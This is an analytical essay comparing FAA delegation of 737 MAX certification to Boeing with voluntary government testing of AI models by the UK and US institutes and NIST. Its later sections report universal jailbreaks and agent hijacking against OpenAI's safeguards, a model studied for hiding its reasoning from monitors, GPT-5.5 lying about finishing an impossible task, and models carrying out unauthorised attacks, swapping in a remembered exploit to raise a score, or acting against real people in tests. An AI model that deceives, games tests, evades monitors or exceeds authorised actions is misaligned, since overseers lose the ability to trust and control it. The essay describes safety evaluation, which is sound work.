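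A whistleblower gave the House committee the results of a survey that Boeing conducted in November 2016. Of the designees who responded, 39 percent perceived undue pressure and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey is unusually good evidence because Boeing conducted it before either crash and had no reason to exaggerate the problem. It doesn't show how often pressure changed a decision. Designees who felt pressured may also have been more likely to respond, or more afraid to.

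In a survey of the FAA's safety staff, 56 percent of respondents in the certification service thought that outside pressure, including from industry, interfered with safety decisions. One employee compared meetings with Boeing to "showing up to a knife fight with Nerf weapons". The results are harder to interpret because only 1,814 of 7,147 employees responded, and they did so between October 2019 and February 2020, when they already knew about the crashes and the criticism.

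In February 2021 the DOT Office of Inspector General reported that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. However, it found that FAA guidance did not deal adequately with new technology in old aircraft models, and that the agency had not fully understood Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the Lion Air crash. *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021) reported the inspector general's conclusion that the FAA still had much work to do.

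The investigators disagreed more about what to conclude than about what had happened. Chao's experts reasoned that because everyone had followed the process, it should be improved rather than replaced. The House staff argued that if an aircraft model could comply with the rules and still crash twice in five months, the system must be fundamentally flawed. Both sides could be partly right, because a system that works well for familiar parts may fail when a company adds an unfamiliar one and describes it as familiar.

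### How much delegation contributed

Delegation was probably a major cause, though other failures were also needed. It put Boeing employees in charge of the MCAS safety documents and separated those employees from the FAA engineers who might have challenged them. The joint review panel and the House staff thought that FAA specialists who fully understood MCAS would probably have noticed that it could overpower the pilots' other controls.

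How the FAA delegated may have mattered as much as how much it delegated. A former Boeing engineer who had worked under both systems told the Seattle Times that under the older one, designees knew they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would. He thought this check had disappeared. This is one person's recollection, but it fits the change in supervision that came with ODA.

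However, FAA staff made some of the worst decisions themselves, and could have made them even if the agency had used no designees. They let Boeing remove MCAS from the manual and agreed that pilots did not need simulator training. They also accepted Boeing's argument that a modern crew alerting system, which helps pilots sort out several warnings at once, would be impractical and too expensive. The 737 remained the only Boeing airliner family without one.

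That last concession was possible because the rules for modifying old designs let Boeing certify the MAX as an amendment to the 1967 aircraft and seek exceptions from newer standards. A modern alerting system might have reduced the confusion in both cockpits, but it would not have given MCAS a second sensor. Even after the Lion Air crash, FAA staff did not find that Boeing's incomplete failure analysis had broken the regulations. A government engineer who checked the documents only for compliance might therefore have approved them too.

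Boeing wanted MCAS to attract little attention because of commercial pressure. That pressure would have existed without delegation, but delegation left people exposed to it in charge of many of the checks. The FAA then missed another chance to catch the mistake because of poor internal communication. If the Seattle test pilots had told their colleagues about the redesign, the FAA might have reconsidered the manual and taken the safety assessment back from Boeing, even with so much of the work delegated.

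The House staff called the result "regulatory capture". MCAS fits Carpenter and Moss's standard poorly, because the officials who made the key decisions did not know enough to favour Boeing deliberately. A dispute over the MAX's rudder cable fits better, because senior managers knew about the objections and sided with Boeing. FAA specialists worried that fragments from an exploding engine could cut the cable, as had happened to the hydraulic lines of an airliner that crashed in Iowa in 1989, killing 112 people. A safety review panel also recommended changes, but the managers overruled both the specialists and the panel and certified the design. Managers may sometimes have good reasons to overrule specialists, so the decision alone doesn't prove they were serving Boeing's interests.

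### Reform, and another accident

In November 2020 the FAA let the MAX fly again after Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare both sensors and to activate only once for each high reading. These changes dealt with the first two problems in the FAA's review of the software, which were its reliance on one sensor and its repeated commands.

The following month Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command. Before the FAA delegates a critical safety assessment, it must check the assumptions about how pilots will respond. The agency can now also approve individual designees and penalise managers who interfere with them. These provisions closely match what went wrong with MCAS, but they still depend on the FAA having enough engineers to judge what companies disclose.

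The FAA also took back some of Boeing's powers to inspect finished aircraft. From 2019, FAA inspectors issued the airworthiness certificate for every new MAX. Funk reported that they took over the same work for the 787 in 2022 because of problems with production quality. Boeing kept its wider authorisation, which the FAA renewed that year for three years instead of the five Boeing had wanted.

On 5 January 2024 a panel covering an unused exit blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Nobody died. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed the panel to reach damaged rivets and had not replaced the four bolts that secured it. Delegation alone does not explain the accident, because an FAA inspector, not a Boeing employee, had issued the certificate for that aircraft. By then a cabin wall hid the missing bolts, so a final inspection could not make up for poor checks earlier in production. The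 head of the FAA later admitted that the agency had relied too much on auditing paperwork and too little on inspecting the work.

The expert panel that Congress had ordered in the 2020 Act reported the following month. Its members had begun work before the accident and interviewed more than 250 people. They found a "disconnect" between what Boeing's senior managers said about safety and what other employees experienced. Boeing had reorganised the supervision of its designees, which made retaliation less likely, but the panel thought it could still happen.

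After the accident, the FAA limited MAX production to 38 aircraft a month. This gave the agency leverage over Boeing that it had lacked when it only reviewed documents, because Boeing lost revenue each month the limit stayed in place. The FAA has since raised the limit in steps, to 47 a month by the summer of 2026.

The FAA has also returned most of the powers it took away. In May 2025 it renewed Boeing's authorisation for another three years. That September, Boeing and the FAA began taking weekly turns at final checks. Boeing regained responsibility for all the final checks in July 2026, after what Walsh (2026), in *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications*, described as an eight-month safety review. FAA head Bryan Bedford said that government inspectors could now concentrate on finding defects earlier in production. This is a reasonable use of their time after the Alaska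 accident, provided that the FAA sends them to the factory floor.

The dispute about cockpit alerts also continued. The 2020 Act would have barred the FAA from certifying new models without a modern alerting system after December 2022. The MAX 7 and MAX 10 were still uncertified by then, and Boeing persuaded Congress to lift the deadline for both. In return, Congress required an additional check on angle-of-attack readings and a way for pilots to silence a false stall warning. Older MAX aircraft would need both changes within three years of the MAX 10's certification. *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the FAA certified the MAX 10 on 20 October 2026, which triggered the new requirements for the whole fleet.

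Boeing still had enough influence to change a safety law written because of its own aircraft, but it had to ask Congress publicly and accept conditions. In 2016, it had needed only an email to get MCAS removed from the manual.

### The FAA's survival and its reputation abroad

None of the four investigations proposed replacing the FAA. After the crashes, Congress gave the agency more power over manufacturers, and both they and the airlines still needed its certificates. Judged only by its survival, the FAA strongly supports the argument that companies' dependence protects an oversight body. But the agency had become so dependent on Boeing for information and labour that it approved a dangerous system without understanding it.

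The damage was greater abroad, where the FAA's authority depends on other regulators' trust. In March 2019 many of them grounded the MAX while the FAA was still defending it. AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* called the joint review a blow to the FAA's long-standing position as the leading aviation authority.

Foreign regulators also stopped treating the FAA's approval as sufficient when the MAX returned to service. The European Union's aviation safety agency carried out its own review and flight tests, and cleared the aircraft in January 2021, about ten weeks after the FAA. Its director said the agency would examine American designs more independently in future. Canada added its own requirements. Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with the MAX until January 2023, though poor relations between China and the United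 States may have contributed to the delay.

Manufacturers can no longer count on other major regulators to accept an FAA certificate almost automatically, but some trust in the FAA survived. Brazil's regulator followed the FAA within days, and the Europeans accepted most of its technical solution. The grounding lasted 20 months in the United States and cost Boeing more than $20 billion. In terms of the earlier model, Boeing's years of work to reduce *c*, the burden of oversight, also reduced *b*, because one thing Boeing needed from the FAA was an approval that other countries would trust.

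## What AI developers get from government testing

OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers, submit their models to AI institutes for testing under voluntary agreements. They do not need an institute's approval to sell their models, whereas Boeing could not sell the 737 MAX without the FAA's certificate. The two developers' support for an institute therefore depends on how useful its tests are and how easily they could get the same help elsewhere.

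In late 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, according to the *Blog* of AISI, the British institute. By 2026 OpenAI was publishing enough detail for readers to follow a test almost from start to finish.

### The test of GPT-5.5

Before releasing GPT-5.5 in April 2026, OpenAI gave the UK institute two checkpoints, or saved versions of the model. One closely resembled the planned release, and the other refused fewer requests for help with cyberattacks. Testers need a version like this because they can't tell from a refusal whether the model could have done the task. OpenAI did not report how long the institute had in total, but SecureBio, a nonprofit that tested the same model's knowledge of biology, worked from 2 to 9 April.

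The institute measured GPT-5.5's skill at cyberattacks with short exercises and longer simulations. It allowed up to 50 million tokens for each attempt at a short exercise (a token is a short piece of text, on average about three-quarters of an English word). GPT-5.5 solved 90.5 percent of the expert-level exercises at least once in five attempts, compared with 71.4 percent for GPT-5.4. The institute judged GPT-5.5 the strongest model it had tested on the short exercises overall, though its lead was within the margin of error.

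One of the longer simulations was an attack on a corporate network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GPT-5.5 had up to 100 million tokens per attempt and completed the attack once in ten attempts. GPT-5.4 had never completed it. With only ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent. The institute thought GPT-5.5 might be able to attack a small, poorly defended company by itself once it had access to the network. But the simulation had no active defenders, and the model failed a separate simulation based on an industrial control system.

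The institute also tested the safeguards meant to stop GPT-5.5 from helping criminals. Its specialists took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, a method of getting a model to answer almost any request it should refuse. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied. Xander Davies, who leads the team, said in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* that companies try to fix what his team finds and then report back.

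OpenAI made several changes to its safeguards in response. It then gave the institute a version with a configuration error, so the institute could not check whether the final safeguards worked. OpenAI released the model anyway and disclosed the problem in its system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model. The institute published its own account of the cyber results.

Through this test, OpenAI learned of a serious weakness in time to act on it and got an outside estimate of the model's cyber skills to compare with its own. OpenAI itself rated those skills "High" but not "Critical" under its safety rules.

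### Secret knowledge of threats

Governments know things about weapons and hostile hackers that a company can't buy. Some private contractors have security clearances, but the government still decides what they may see. For GPT-5.5, the US centre worked with other government agencies to test whether the model could help biology experts in hypothetical scenarios relevant to national security. It found no broad increase in such abilities over an earlier OpenAI model that had its refusals removed. OpenAI gave access to "their national security expertise" as one reason for working with both governments in OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025). (CAISI was the US centre's name at the time.)

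Outsiders can't easily tell how much classified knowledge adds. The UK institute built its simulated networks around common weaknesses, such as unpatched software and reused passwords, which any good security firm would know about. SecureBio could use its own biology questions to compare GPT-5.5 with human experts. Classified knowledge probably matters most for the narrower question of whether a model's answer would give a real attacker something he lacks.

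A developer can't replace this knowledge, but a government can supply it without an AI institute. Intelligence agencies already hold much of it and could test models themselves. In Britain, the institute and the intelligence agencies are close. The institute's interim director, Adam Beaumont, was previously chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. If GCHQ took over the most sensitive tests, as the armed forces took over the Bureau of Standards' weapons work, developers would still get the service.

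### Finding weak safeguards

The best evidence that developers value government testers is OpenAI's work with the UK institute from May to August 2025. The institute tested OpenAI's protections against biological misuse in GPT-5 and in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. The two teams met about once a week. OpenAI gave the institute prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models without some of the usual restrictions, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor users' conversations. It also turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts.

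The institute submitted more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI fixed some of the problems by changing the product and others by retraining the classifiers, programs that detect harmful requests. The institute said that by the end, finding a universal attack took sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before they found one.

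In July 2025 the US centre found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. It first thought attackers could not use them, but then combined them with a method of hijacking AI agents and got past OpenAI's protections in about half of its attempts. An attacker could have controlled the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

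Government testers are good at finding weaknesses in AI systems. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that its testers found them in every system they tested. But it also states that the expert effort needed for certain attacks differed 40-fold between two models released six months apart, so the work is getting harder and will need more people or better automation.

Developers can supply both. In 2025, OpenAI's other internal and external tests of its biological safeguards took more than 5,000 hours. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used over 700,000 hours of graphics-chip time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, equivalent to about 80 chips running for a year. The institute can still find what others overlook, as any new team of skilled attackers might, so it is a valuable extra tester but not an indispensable one.

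### Inspect and other free tools

The UK institute released Inspect, its software for running evaluations, in 2024. To test whether a model can repair faulty programs, for example, a tester gives Inspect a set of them, the tools the model may use and a way of scoring the result. Inspect then runs the model on each program, often in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment where mistakes can't damage anything else. It records every step so the tester can see why an attempt failed. The institute has since added ready-made evaluations, tools for building sandboxes and Inspect Scout, which helps testers analyse the records.

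Without Inspect, each tester would have to write similar software, and small differences between their programs could change the scores. But Inspect is open source, so anyone may copy and modify it, and developers could keep using and maintaining it if the institute closed. By contrast, somebody has to coordinate new CVE numbers every day. Inspect wins the institute goodwill and spreads its methods, but it gives companies little reason to defend the institute's budget.

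### The July 2026 finding on test budgets

The institute's research on measurement may be harder to replace than its software. In July 2026 it warned that a test with a small token limit can make a model look much weaker than it is. An agent attacking a network uses tokens to read files, try commands and recover from mistakes. If it reaches the limit halfway through, the tester records a failure even though the agent might have succeeded with a higher limit.

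The evidence comes from *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), which compared up to 12 models on seven sets of tasks in subjects from medicine to cybersecurity. The researchers ran five separate attempts at each task and recorded how many tokens a model had used when it first succeeded. For cybersecurity, they used earlier results from ten models on 71 short tasks, with a limit of 50 million tokens, and from five models on the 32-step network attack, with a limit of 100 million.

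According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, all ten models were still improving on the short tasks when they reached the token limit. Models solved about 8 percent of these tasks only with 10 million tokens or more, and none completed the network attack with fewer than 30 million. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the best recent models had an 80 percent chance of completing tasks that take a human expert about two hours. With 50 million, they had the same chance of completing tasks that take an expert about 14 hours.

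The limit also affects how fast models appear to improve. For models from the past year, the trend was about 60 percent steeper with the larger limit. If a test with the smaller limit suggested that cyber skills were doubling every four months, a trend 60 percent steeper would mean doubling every two and a half months.

More tokens do not improve results on every task. On a set of difficult medical questions, going far beyond the usual token limit added only 0.3 points. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that larger budgets improved results on attack exercises but made no meaningful difference on defensive ones. The UK institute's cyber tests also gave models feedback on whether they had succeeded, which helped them decide whether to keep trying. Real attackers can often see whether they have broken in, but the institute's result may not apply to work where mistakes are harder to notice.

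This makes a credible test considerably more expensive for an institute. Five attempts at each of 71 tasks could use 17.75 billion tokens with a limit of 50 million per attempt, 20 times as many as with a limit of 2.5 million. At an assumed price of $2 per million tokens, the cost would rise from $1,775 to $35,500, or somewhat less because successful attempts stop early. The UK institute, which has £66 million a year according to AISI's *About*, could easily afford that for one model, but testers have to examine several versions and repeat the tests after fixes. Thirty rounds would cost just over $1 million, about a tenth of the roughly $10 million that the US centre will receive this year. Tests of biology or safeguards would cost extra.

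The UK institute warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). The institute is trying to predict the results of high-budget tests from cheaper ones, and has released a tool that stops a test once the result is precise enough. If these methods don't save enough money, an institute may have to ask developers for free use of their models, which would make it more dependent on the companies it tests.

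The finding also helps developers avoid underestimating their own models. But once the institute has published it, they can run longer tests without the institute's help. A March 2026 AISI study on the same subject already included results from Irregular, a private security company.

### NIST's tests on unseen data

A model can also look stronger than it is if its training data included the test questions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a model that failed to exploit the software flaw in one exercise, then recalled a different published flaw and used it instead. The score improved, but it no longer measured what OpenAI wanted to test.

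NIST's AI Technology Evaluation, which opened in July 2026, avoids this by using data that developers have never seen. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* places it under its Information Technology Laboratory, which is separate from the US centre. A genetics laboratory, for example, could provide unpublished images and a question about them. NIST would run several developers' models on the images in a closed environment and publish each model's score. The genetics laboratory would learn which model suited its work, and the developers would get a fair comparison with their rivals.

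The programme is still very small. It began with one model and three tests, which covered quantum science, genomics and public-safety video. NIST (2026) hopes eventually to have hundreds, but the timing depends on its capacity and on how many organisations take part.

Participation is voluntary and the scores are public, unlike NIST's calibration reports, so a developer that expects a poor result can decline to take part. A developer can also find test data its model has not seen without NIST's help. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used unpublished measurements from a biotechnology company and from academic researchers. NIST's advantage is that several competing companies could accept the same test, but NIST will be hard to replace only if many of them do.

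In August 2026 NIST also published a draft framework for designing AI evaluations. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a four-stage method that organisations can adapt to their own needs. The method could improve many tests, but two companies could follow it and still produce results that nobody can compare. A shared test would therefore be much more like the national standard for the volt than this framework is.

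### Credibility with governments and customers

There is little evidence so far that government tests help developers win customers. OpenAI said in 2025 that its work with the two institutes increased AI adoption, but it offered no evidence that customers had asked for the tests. The clearest sign of the tests' credibility is that security experts widely cited the UK institute's findings on Anthropic's Claude Mythos in 2026.

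Neither government endorses the models it tests, and NIST's *FAQs* warn participants not to present its results as an endorsement. A developer can say that a government tested its model, but not that the model passed.

The UK institute has at least shown that it will publish findings that embarrass a developer. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was better aligned than its predecessor, meaning more likely to act as its developers intended. Later that month the UK institute published an evaluation in which Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's previous models. A customer who read both would have some reason to trust the institute's favourable findings.

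An institute can lose credibility through its own mistakes. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how, in July 2026, AI agents in one of its cyber tests took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI disclosed the incident itself, but a developer might reasonably hesitate to give it access to another unreleased model.

### Public and private evaluators

Several outside organisations tested GPT-5.5 before its release, which allows an unusually direct comparison of their findings. Irregular found that the model could solve 7 of 11 long cyberattack scenarios, up from 5 for GPT-5.4, and that the average success rate had risen from 9 to 26 percent. Irregular also concluded that the model would help novices considerably. These results agree well with the UK institute's findings, so OpenAI would have known about the improvement even if no government had tested the model.

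SecureBio gave OpenAI more detail on biology than the US centre did, at least in the results OpenAI published, but SecureBio did not systematically test whether a determined user could get around the safeguards. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, found that GPT-5.5 lied about completing an impossible programming task in 29 percent of trials, compared with 7 percent for GPT-5.4. METR, a nonprofit, specialises in measuring how long a task AI agents can complete. The UK institute used 211 of METR's software tasks in its own research on token budgets.

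| Tester | Access | Main expertise | Funding | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own team | Full, including training | Its own models | Company budget | Company decides |
| METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio | What the developer grants | Long tasks, deception, biology | Donations, grants or fees | Often in the developer's report |
| Irregular and similar firms | What the developer grants | Cyberattacks, safeguards | Mainly clients' fees | Often in the developer's report |
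| Intelligence agencies | What the developer grants | Secret threats | Government | Rarely |
| UK institute | What the developer grants | Cyberattacks, safeguards | Government, £66 million a year | Its own reports, though it keeps some work private |
| US centre | What the developer grants | Cyberattacks, national security | Government, about $10 million this year | Its own reports and developers' reports |

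Apollo's result is evidence that a private evaluator's unfavorable findings can reach the public. But OpenAI published it in its own document, so outsiders can't tell what the company left out. A firm that depends on a few developers for its fees also has a reason to avoid offending them. The UK institute has more freedom because the government funds it, but it still needs the developers' cooperation. It also shares much of its research only with companies and government agencies, as The Star reported.

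### Testing without the power to require it

AI institutes have to negotiate for testing time that an aviation regulator could demand. By the time OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the UK institute had studied whether the model could hide its reasoning from the systems that monitor it. The institute found worrying abilities, but its testing time was limited and it could not finish testing Astra as an agent, so it could not say whether the model would actually evade those systems. A regulator with the FAA's powers could have delayed the launch until it had an answer.

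An institute may also test a different version of a model from the one the public gets. After AISI first tested Claude Mythos Preview, it received a newer checkpoint that performed better and became the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks. Under a voluntary arrangement, the developer decides whether the institute can test a changed model. Boeing, by contrast, was supposed to tell the FAA when it made its MCAS flight-control software more powerful, but didn't.

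AISI can test products already on sale and open-weight models without the developer's permission. Anyone can download an open-weight model because its developer has published the weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. In a comparison of open-weight models, AISI found that China's DeepSeek V4-Pro had cyber skills similar to those of a leading American model released five months earlier. But AISI can't test a private model before release without the developer's help. In *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, it credits its 2025 results partly to information and tools that only the companies could provide.

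This makes testing less of a burden to an AI developer than certification is to an aircraft manufacturer. Boeing had to lobby Congress to reduce the burden of oversight (*c* in the earlier model), whereas an AI developer can reduce it by giving the institute fewer model versions or less time to test them. The developer therefore has little reason to want the institute abolished, but it also has a good deal of control over what the institute can discover.

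### What would be hard to replace

If the UK institute closed, a developer would find it hardest to replace the government's secret knowledge of threats. It would also lose a skilled tester that does not depend on its fees and can publish its own findings. Private evaluators could not fully match that independence, although a developer would miss it only if customers or officials cared who did the testing. The developer would lose less of the institute's other useful work, because it could keep using Inspect and the published research and hire others for much of the safeguard testing.

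NIST's shared tests could become indispensable if buyers began to expect the scores, as they expect a calibrated instrument to be traceable to a national standard. The programme launched with one model, so it is far from that point. For now, developers have good reasons to work with government testers but weaker reasons to defend any particular institute, especially if an intelligence agency could take over the part of its work they need most.

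## The US centre for testing AI models

The US centre has relied on developers' goodwill since it opened, so its history is a fair test of whether companies that use a government tester will also protect it. In 2024 many of them asked Congress to establish it in law. Since then a new president has revoked the order that led to its creation, and White House officials have stopped it from publishing its findings. The centre still exists and now has agreements with more companies, but it has lost much of its independence.

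### Founding and the letters of 2024

President Biden's 2023 executive order established the centre, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. It began within NIST as the US AI Safety Institute, and in 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test their models. Its supporters wanted Congress to establish it in law before another president could close it.

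In July 2024 a coalition of 49 organisations, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, wrote to the leaders of the two responsible committees. They argued that many businesses were hesitating to adopt AI partly because of the risks, and that agreed guidelines would reassure them. Firms outside the technology industry especially needed guidelines because they could not develop their own tests. The signatories also mentioned that NIST had no regulatory authority, evidently as a point in its favour.

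Google and Anthropic joined them for a second letter in October, which the software trade association SIIA (2024) also signed. More than 60 organisations now asked the leaders of both chambers to authorise the institute before the end of the year and to fund its research and pre-deployment testing. They warned that the United States might otherwise let "other countries write the rules".

This looked like the kind of coalition that Carpenter thinks an independent agency needs. It included chipmakers, a defence contractor, a retailers' federation, several universities and groups that worry about catastrophic risks from AI. But signing a letter takes little effort. Meta and Amazon signed both letters, yet neither was among the five developers named when the centre announced its testing agreements in May 2026.

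Committees in both chambers had already approved suitable bills, the House Science Committee by voice vote, according to Tech Policy Press' *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space, and Technology Committee*. Neither became law, and both expired when that Congress ended, so their sponsors had to start again in January 2025. The legislative hurdles that Wilson thought protected existing programmes held back the institute, and support from most large AI developers was not enough to overcome them.

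### Survival under a new name

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office. The institute remained open, but the government-wide dismissals of probationary employees that followed particularly threatened it, because it was little more than a year old and probably had few staff who had finished their probation. Axios later wrote of "significant changes" at the beginning of Trump's term, when observers expected the institute to turn from making AI safer to speeding up AI development.

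In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, re-established the US AI Safety Institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. He made it the AI industry's main point of contact in the federal government for testing and research on commercial systems. This was a useful service for companies, which might otherwise have had to deal with several agencies separately.

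The centre kept testing models, with more emphasis on national security and foreign competitors. It evaluated models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and asked for advice on how companies could deploy AI agents securely. It also expanded a Biden-era taskforce of experts from other parts of the government, including the Defense and Energy departments and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive computer systems.

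MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, said in 2026 that the centre had survived the change of administration with a different name and mission. The companies that had signed the 2024 letters may have argued for it in private. But the new mission also matched the administration's existing aims of beating China in AI and keeping regulation light, and the centre could serve both without any power over American developers.

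### New agreements in May 2026

On 5 May 2026 the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models. It had also renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect Lutnick's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan.

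Under these agreements the centre can test a model before or after its release. Developers often supply versions with weakened safeguards or none, as OpenAI did for the UK institute's tests of GPT-5.5. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified facilities. An ordinary private evaluator could not easily offer either.

The companies may have had other reasons to sign. A day earlier, Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) had reported that the White House was considering requiring the Pentagon to test any model that federal, state or local governments used. The White House's attitude had changed after Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking skills. Its officials had met technology companies and trade groups the previous week to discuss the security risks.

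A developer that expects compulsory testing has a good reason to agree first to voluntary testing by a body that cannot block a release. The new agreements therefore do not clearly show that companies valued the tests for their own sake. The agreements may also have been under negotiation for months, in which case their timing is weak evidence of why companies signed.

### Ten million dollars and a bill

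Congress gave the centre up to $10 million for fiscal year 2026. ABC News put this at about one-eighth of the budget of the centre's British counterpart.

In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced a bill to establish the centre in law. It would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, but the appropriations committees would still have to provide the money each year. The text from the House Science Committee (2026) would give the commerce secretary 60 days after enactment to establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation", changing the centre's name again.

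Obernolte himself thought the funding was too low. He offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year, or $600 million over the six years instead of $120 million, and then withdrew it. Roll Call reported that he did not think anyone could yet know the right figure. Brian Babin, the committee's chairman, also favoured more than $20 million a year but did not want the amount to endanger the bill. Obernolte withdrew another amendment that would have lifted a limit on how many technical experts the centre could hire.

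According to the House Science Committee, members expanded the centre's duties to include standards for AI agents, research on how to explain what models do, and an assessment of how far AI systems can carry out AI research by themselves. The bill would double the centre's budget, but the centre would have to do all this as well as test models, and testing is becoming more expensive as models use more computing time.

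The committee approved the bill by 29 votes to 0 on 25 June, a week after its introduction. AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) listed five Republican and two Democratic co-sponsors. The committee vote was still the latest recorded action in early August, according to Modern Action, a website that tracks legislation. The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), a bill from February, also has a section on the centre. Any bill that has not passed both chambers when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire, as the 2024 bills did.

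This history fits the free-riding explanation for NIST's vulnerability database. Almost everybody in the debate agrees the centre is useful, and no member of the committee voted against it. But somebody would have had to campaign for an extra $80 million a year, and each company that benefits can leave that to the others.

A law would make the centre harder to abolish, but would do less to protect its independence. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, also drafted a much wider AI bill that would put the centre into law. Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary would appoint the director under that draft. A secretary who disliked the centre's findings could therefore appoint a director less likely to produce similar ones.

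The reaction to the wider draft also suggests that companies are less supportive of compulsory measures. The draft would require developers to report accidents to the centre and accept audits by organisations that the centre licensed. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported some resistance from industry to those provisions. Obernolte's narrower bill would make participation in testing voluntary.

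### What Altman asked for

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, spent the first week of June 2026 in Washington. According to people familiar with his message, he urged Congress to give the Commerce Department more money for AI testing and to reject any requirement that the government approve AI models before release. He also wanted the government to hire more scientists with expertise in cybersecurity, biological weapons and national security (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*).

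In the earlier model, more scientists would raise *b*, the value of the tests to OpenAI, and not requiring approval would keep *c*, the burden of oversight, low. Aircraft manufacturers made similar requests in 2019, when they asked Congress to protect the FAA's funding and to make sure the agency carried out the new delegation rules. In both cases, companies wanted the government to be good at testing but to have little control over when they could sell their products.

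There is also a reasonable public-interest case for Altman's position. If every new model had needed approval from a centre with a budget of $10 million a year, companies would soon have faced a queue like the FAA's. Congress might then have let companies do more of the checking themselves, as it did in aviation. A government that wants to approve models some day will first need the testers Altman was asking for.

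His request is still among the best evidence that a developer will put political effort into an AI institute. It was specific, it involved money, and it favoured the Commerce Department even though the administration was already considering a larger role for the security agencies. It is much weaker evidence that OpenAI would have defended a centre with the power to delay its launches, though by September the company was supporting binding rules.

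### Three directors and no publications

The centre's leadership problems had begun that spring. According to Reuters, Lutnick invited Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to help manage the centre around April 2026. In April the centre also hired Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as its director, and the administration reportedly forced him out after four days. The administration had already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute over military use of the company's models. Burns's connection to Anthropic may have counted against him, though this is a guess.

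His successor, Chris Fall, who had worked at the Energy Department and in the White House science office, resigned after three months. SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months* reported that Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, would lead the centre temporarily, and in November he was still doing both jobs. An acting director who also runs a much larger agency has less time and less personal reason to resist pressure on the centre.

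The most serious loss of independence came in June. The Wall Street Journal reported on 9 June that administration officials, including Cairncross, had told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out a new executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Journal, attributes the pause to growing concern that advanced models could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. The centre was to continue its evaluations internally. OpenAI had called for a stronger centre a week before.

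Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected on 26 June. In his office's *CAISI Letter* (2026), he asked Kratsios and Cairncross to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible". Budd argued that open findings help other researchers, that leading AI companies trusted the centre, and that its reports had warned businesses about security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models. He also praised the NSA's expertise and wanted it to work with the centre. In August, other members of Congress began to ask why the reports had stopped. The centre was still not publishing in November.

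Some secrecy is justified, because a detailed account of how a model helped testers plan an attack could also help an attacker. But a tester can usually publish a score and a general description without revealing the method. The UK institute does this and keeps other work private. Stopping publication entirely also withholds reports that would help nobody build a weapon, such as a comparison of American and Chinese models.

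Industry's reaction to the pause is harder to interpret than its support for testing. American developers gained from published comparisons in which Chinese models did badly, so they had some reason to want publication to continue, but reports on their own models were more of a risk. If the centre sends a model's test results only to the developer and other agencies, the developer gets most of the benefit without the embarrassment. A company could therefore have sincerely wanted a better-funded centre while caring very little whether it published its work.

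The pause could also leave developers' own system cards, such as OpenAI's for GPT-5.5, as the main public source on the centre's work. If that happened, readers could not check whether a company had left out anything unfavourable.

### The executive order and the NSA

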